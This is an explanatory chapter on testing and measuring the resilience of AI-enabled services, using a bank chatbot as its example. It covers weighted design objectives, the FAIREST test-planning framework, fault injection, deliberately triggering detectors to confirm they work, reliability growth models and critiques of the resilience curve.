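Here *g* is a set of design choices, such as the type of model and the alarm thresholds, and *G* contains the choices that the available resources allow. *J* is performance under normal conditions, *R* measures overall resilience under disturbances, and η is a weight between 0 and 1. If *R* is the average performance during a disturbed period of length *T*, and ideal performance is 1, then *R* = 1 − *L*/*T*, which connects the objective to the loss integral.

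Suppose the bank is choosing between two designs, whose scores here are invented. A lean design has *J* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.70, and a protected design has *J* = 0.93 and *R* = 0.90. With η = 0.5, the protected design scores 0.915 overall and the lean design scores 0.825. The protected design scores higher for any η below about 0.91.

By choosing η, the designer agrees to give up as much as (1 − η)/η points of normal performance for each point of resilience gained. This limit is one point at η = 0.5 and about 0.11 points at η = 0.9.

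One way to choose η is to set it to the fraction of time without disturbances. If disturbances take up 2% of the year, η is 0.98, the objective equals the average performance over the year, and the lean design scores higher, at 0.945 against 0.929. A bank that still prefers the protected design is assuming that a point lost during a disturbance does about five times as much harm as a point lost on an ordinary day. This can be sensible, because a customer whose card fails once can usually try another, but thousands of failures in the same hour may overwhelm the contact centre.

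*R* depends on which disturbances the designer simulated and how they were weighted, so a disturbance that nobody thought of has no weight, whatever the value of η. The weighted sum also lets a high *J* make up for a very low *R*. With η = 0.9, a design that scores 0.97 on normal days and 0.60 under disturbance ranks above one that scores 0.93 on both, with a total of 0.933 against 0.930. A bank with an impact tolerance should first discard every design that breaches it, and use the weighted sum only to choose among the rest.

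### Planning the tests with FAIREST

The value of *R* in the objective has to come from tests. Virginia Tech's FAIREST framework, sponsored by the US defence department, includes the draft taxonomy of disturbances described earlier, but it is mainly a method for planning such tests. According to SERC, it addresses the period from when an AI-enabled system's performance drops until engineers have rebuilt the system. Ordinary accuracy tests of a model do not cover this period.

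The method builds on FOREST, SERC's earlier framework for systems in general. The FOREST slides (SERC, 2021) break a system's response to adversity into steps and suggest what to test at each one. For sensing, testers check how quickly and accurately the system detects trouble. For isolation, they check whether the automated diagnosis is right and whether further diagnosis is worth the delay. They also count the responses available for each loss scenario and check that the backup modes are actually available.

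FAIREST adapts this idea to AI. SERC's technical report lists nine elements for writing testable requirements, grouped into three phases: resilience planning, resilient response, and human-AI teaming. The elements are interconnected, so testers don't have to follow a fixed order. The project's web summary names only eight, which the table applies to the bank chatbot's embedding mismatch. The tests in the table are illustrative and do not come from SERC.

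| Element | A possible test for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Degradation detection | How many minutes pass before an alarm? |
| Root cause attribution | Do engineers trace the bad answers to the index, or do they blame the language model? |
| Response | Does keyword search take over? |
| Evaluation | Is keyword search good enough to use for this fault? |
| Operator confidence | Does the engineer on duty trust the alarm enough to act on it? |
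| Operator readiness | Has that engineer practised the switch? |
| Execution assurance | Did the switch take effect on every server? |
| Retesting | Does the repaired index pass a fixed set of questions before customers use it again? |

Each row can become a requirement that another person can check, such as "an alarm within 15 minutes in 95% of trials". The list is more useful than a robustness score because it shows which step failed. A chatbot that raised the alarm after two minutes would still do badly if the engineer ignored the alarm.

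The team's minefield simulation suits the purpose well because poor visibility reduces what the agents can detect without breaking any software, and the agents have to notice the change and alter their route. The agents using the framework's strategy hit fewer mines, but SERC's summary doesn't give the number of mines or runs. The result is evidence that the method is workable from start to finish, but it provides little evidence of how much protection the method adds.

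SERC also plans threshold values and simulated cyberattacks as future work. For now, a bank that used FAIREST would get a good list of questions but have to decide for itself what counts as a pass.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system responds. Engineers often call it chaos engineering when they do this in a running service or a close copy of one. They choose a measure of performance, predict what will happen to it, and limit how many users the experiment can affect. They also need a way to stop the experiment at once.

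The bank could build a copy of its chatbot, send it a copy of real questions, and rebuild the index with the wrong embedding model at 10:00. Suppose that performance falls to 0.4, an alarm leads an engineer to turn on keyword search at 10:20, and performance rises to 0.7 until the old index returns at 11:00. The loss is

$$0.6\times 20 + 0.3\times 40 = 24\ \text{performance-minutes}.$$

Half of this loss came after the fallback had taken over, so a better fallback would reduce it as much as a faster alarm would. Without an alarm, the mismatch could last nine days, as it did in the real case, and the loss would be 5.4 performance-days, over 300 times as much.

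A copy is safer to test than the live service, but it may differ from it in important ways. Even small differences can cause failures, as Wu found with his agent runtime. He developed it in a Linux container and ran it on a Mac, where several standard commands behave differently or do not exist. A protective wrapper relied on a command that the Mac lacked, so it reported every tool as unavailable. A text-processing command accepted malformed characters in development but stopped on them in production, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days. Wu also released one fix twice in a day after checking it only in development, and it was broken both times. His rules now require a check on the production machine.

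Tests can also contain the same mistake as the code they check. One function in Wu's system looked for a file in three places, but the deployment process had put it in a fourth. The unit tests passed because they used artificial folders based on the same wrong assumption. The function silently fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. Fault injection is more likely to expose such errors if someone other than the code's author designs the faults.

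A few successful trials are weak evidence of resilience. If a chatbot recovers in all 20 of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5%. This calculation is valid only if the trials are a random sample of the faults that matter, and repeated trials of a single fault are not.

### Testing the detectors

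When a detector never raises an alarm, the system may be healthy or the detector may be broken. Wu's 67 checks that ran an empty line of code were broken, and for months they looked exactly like checks that had found nothing wrong.

Deliberately causing a fault is a faster way to find a dead detector than waiting for an alarm. Suppose 5% of a bank's detectors are dead, and a working one raises an alarm about once in 100 days. After 30 quiet days, the chance that a particular detector is dead has risen only to about 7%. If the bank instead causes a fault that a working detector would catch 95% of the time, an alarm proves that the detector works, while silence raises the chance that it is dead from 5% to about 51%, high enough that someone should inspect it straight away.

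Wu calls this practice sabotage validation. He breaks the thing that a check protects and confirms that the check fires. The experiment must also confirm that the alarm reaches a person, because Wu counts a failure as silent if nobody receives a usable signal, even if a log recorded the error. In one case, a quirk of the Mac's command shell had disabled the alarm that a watchdog program was supposed to raise about itself.

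*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, similarly requires testers to trigger the detectors in both the model and the surrounding software with harmful inputs and check whether the protective response follows. Testers must also generate bad model outputs that the surrounding software should intercept. This second requirement matters for the bank because a good model might rarely produce such outputs during a test, leaving the surrounding software untested. For the fraud check, a tester could replace the model with a few lines of code that return 0.02 for every payment.

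Testers should also feed the detector normal data, because sabotage tests do not reveal false alarms.

### Does the service improve over time?

Fault injection covers failures that somebody chose. To find out whether repairs are making a service more dependable in use, engineers can fit a reliability growth model to the failures that occur by themselves. In a common version, the expected number of failures after an amount of use *t* is

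$$E[N(t)] = a\,t^{\,b}.$$

If *b* is below 1, failures become rarer as the team fixes their causes. If *b* equals 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *b* is above 1, the service is getting worse. Suppose a chatbot has 20 failures in its first 100,000 questions and 40 in its first 400,000. Then *b* = 0.5, and the current rate is 5 failures per 100,000 questions. The overall average of 10 per 100,000 would make the service look twice as bad as it now is.

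Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt these models to AI. A repair may be a retrained model, a revised policy or a stricter check on what an agent can do. The amount of use may be measured in miles for a self-driving car, or in task-hours or tool calls for an agent. They insist on recording the amount of use because a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of incidents alone. If the chatbot's failures fall by half in a month when customers ask half as many questions, its failure rate has not changed.

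The standard model fits AI systems awkwardly in several ways. It assumes that a repair doesn't affect the rest of the system, but retraining can change every answer. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence is no longer valid once the model, its documents or its tools change, so engineers must retest whatever the change affects. They recommend requalifying a self-improving system as a new version each time it updates itself. A bank that rents a model would face the same problem if the supplier changed it without notice, and might not know that its evidence was out of date.

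Failures also tend to come in clusters, which increases the uncertainty. If the variance of the counts is four times what independent failures would produce, the margin of error doubles. An apparent improvement over a few months may then be due to chance.

The definition of failure needs as much care as the formula. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. This rewards the right behaviour, but a chatbot that passed every question to a person would have a perfect record, so the bank would also have to track how many questions the chatbot answers itself.

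Pan and colleagues propose a research programme, not a tested model, and one direction they list is growth models that account for changes in the model version and document collection. Wu's records suggest what fitting such a model might show. He counted at least 28 occasions on which an error signal failed to reach anyone. These failures kept occurring at a roughly constant rate as he added defences, each time in a new form. That corresponds to a *b* near 1, even though the new checks could block most of the old failures. The rate does not show that the repairs were useless, because the system was changing and Wu may have become better at noticing problems.

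### The case against the rebound curve

Daniel Eisenberg, Thomas Seager and David Alderson argued in a 2025 paper that the resilience curve, which they call the rebound curve, is a poor model of resilience. In *Resilience in Infrastructure Systems*, a set of slides for a US defence workshop, Alderson (2025) calls the curve an oversimplification that does not help people understand complex systems and could be dangerous as a guide to decisions.

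His main objection is that using the curve to measure resilience confuses a process with its outcome. The curve records how far performance fell and when it returned, but not what people did, how much effort it took or which actions helped. Suppose two banks both restore their fraud checks in an hour. One had rehearsed the rollback, while the other depended on the only engineer who understood the system, who happened to answer the phone while on holiday. Their curves would be identical, even though the first bank is better prepared for the next outage.

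The three critics had earlier tested the curve against a real crisis, the near collapse in 2017 of the Oroville dam, the tallest in the United States. In *What's Wrong with the Critical Functionality Curve for Resilience?*, Eisenberg, Alderson and Seager (2019) drew several curves of the event. The resilience scores changed with the period they chose, and with whether they took the dam's function to be storing water or releasing it. The curves also left out the improvised actions that saved the dam. The three critics add that researchers mostly use such curves to explain concepts or summarise the output of theoretical models, and seldom to chart real crises, so nobody has validated the curves as an aid to decisions.

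*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026), a later paper by two of the critics, uses a hypothetical power system to show how a measure can reverse a decision. The system has a 10% chance of losing 15 megawatt-hours in one blackout and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 in another, and its owners can prevent only one of them.

| Design | Expected loss (MWh) | Chance of losing more than 10 MWh |
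|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 11.5 | 11% |
| Prevent the small blackout | 10.0 | 1% |
| Prevent the large blackout | 1.5 | 10% |

Preventing the large blackout reduces the expected loss more, but preventing the small one reduces the chance of a failure more. If the limit is raised from 10 to just above 15 megawatt-hours, preventing the large blackout is better by both measures. The bank faces the same difficulty if it must choose between reducing its average loss integral and reducing the number of times it breaches its tolerance.

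People who use resilience curves could reasonably reply that the difficulty of choosing a function and a period is a reason to choose both before the test and to plot more than one curve. A bank, for example, can plot uptime, accuracy and waiting time, and report where the results differ. The curve also doesn't have to follow the usual dip and recovery. *A composite metric for evaluating system resilience with non-idealistic performance curves* (Yeligeti, Gils and colleagues, 2025) combines several features of a curve of any shape and includes a critical threshold that the user sets. This method would work for an outage like Cloudflare's, though the user's choice of threshold could again determine which design looks best.

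The objection about process is harder to answer with a better formula, but a written record can supply much of the information missing from the curve. Wu argues that every report on a silent failure should include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. If the report also listed the actions taken, it would show that one bank's recovery depended on a telephone call.

The curve is also more useful in software than at a dam. Nobody can repeat the Oroville crisis with a different spillway, but the bank can inject the same fault with and without a fallback. If it keeps everything else the same, it can attribute the difference between the two curves to the fallback. An outcome measure is suited to this narrow purpose.

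The critics' remaining concern is the future. Alderson wants to measure adaptive capacity, a system's ability to handle challenges that nobody can fully specify in advance. He calls for new mathematics to describe it, but in his slides he leaves this as an open question and offers no replacement for the curve. A bank can approximate the idea by letting outsiders choose a fault and inject it without warning the team on duty. The outsiders would record the curve, what the team tried, whom it had to call and how much spare capacity it had left. But somebody still has to imagine the fault, so good results from such drills are only indirect evidence of how the bank would handle a disturbance that nobody has imagined.
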